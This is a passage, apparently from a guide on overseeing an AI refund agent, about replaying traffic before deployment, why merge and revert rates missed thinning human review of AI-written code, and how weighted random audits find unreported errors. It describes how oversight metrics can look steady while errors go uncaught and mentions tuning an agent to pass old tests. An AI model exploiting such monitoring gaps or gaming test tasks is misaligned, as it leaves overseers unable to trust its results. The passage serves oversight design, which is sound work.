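Replaying recent requests on copied records brings the tests closer to real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a similar exercise, in which OpenAI simulated deployment using internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. A replay is limited because customers might answer the new version's questions differently from the recorded answers. So after a change of model, the agent should go back to proposing actions instead of taking them for a while, or handle only a small share of requests.

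### What merge and revert rates missed

Companies often watch a live system through numbers they already collect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how little companies can learn from them. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer.

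| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

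He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the review process had changed. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many changes, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Reverts don't capture faults that nobody has noticed, and the company may have used AI more for safer changes.

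Review has also become thinner at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that used AI and by 54% for those that did not.

A shop that reviews refunds should expect the same pressure. If the agent doubles the number of proposals and the shop adds no reviewers, the 80% catch rate will probably fall, though the dashboard may still show a steady approval rate. Complaints, like reverts, reveal only some errors, because a customer who receives too little will write in, but one who receives $50 too much probably won't.

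### Auditing live cases

A random audit can find errors that nobody reports. Each week, staff draw cases at random from everything the agent handled, including those that a reviewer approved. They work out the right result from the records and the policy before they look at what the agent did. Auditing a case costs more than a $5 review because a live request has no answer key, but staff only need to audit a sample.

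The company needs to sample a larger share of the riskier cases and then weight the results. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds in a month, 1,000 of which involved a tool error. Staff audit 100 refunds from each group and find 12 wrong among those with a tool error and one wrong among the rest. Pooling the two samples gives a failure rate of 6.5%, but weighting them by the size of each group gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.1%. The pooled figure could lead the company to review every refund, when it would cost less to review only those with a tool error.

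Auditors should also note whether each request resembles any of the test tasks. Li and colleagues left out requests that a company could defensibly resolve in several ways, but real customers will send them. If a quarter of live requests have no counterpart in the tests, the test score provides very little evidence of how well the agent handles them. Those requests should stay at the proposal stage until the company has evidence about them. The audit should also include cases the agent handed to staff, to find those it could have handled itself.

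Every failure the audit finds can become a new test task once staff agree on the right result. The weekly sample still has to come from new requests, because developers will soon adjust the agent to pass the old ones.
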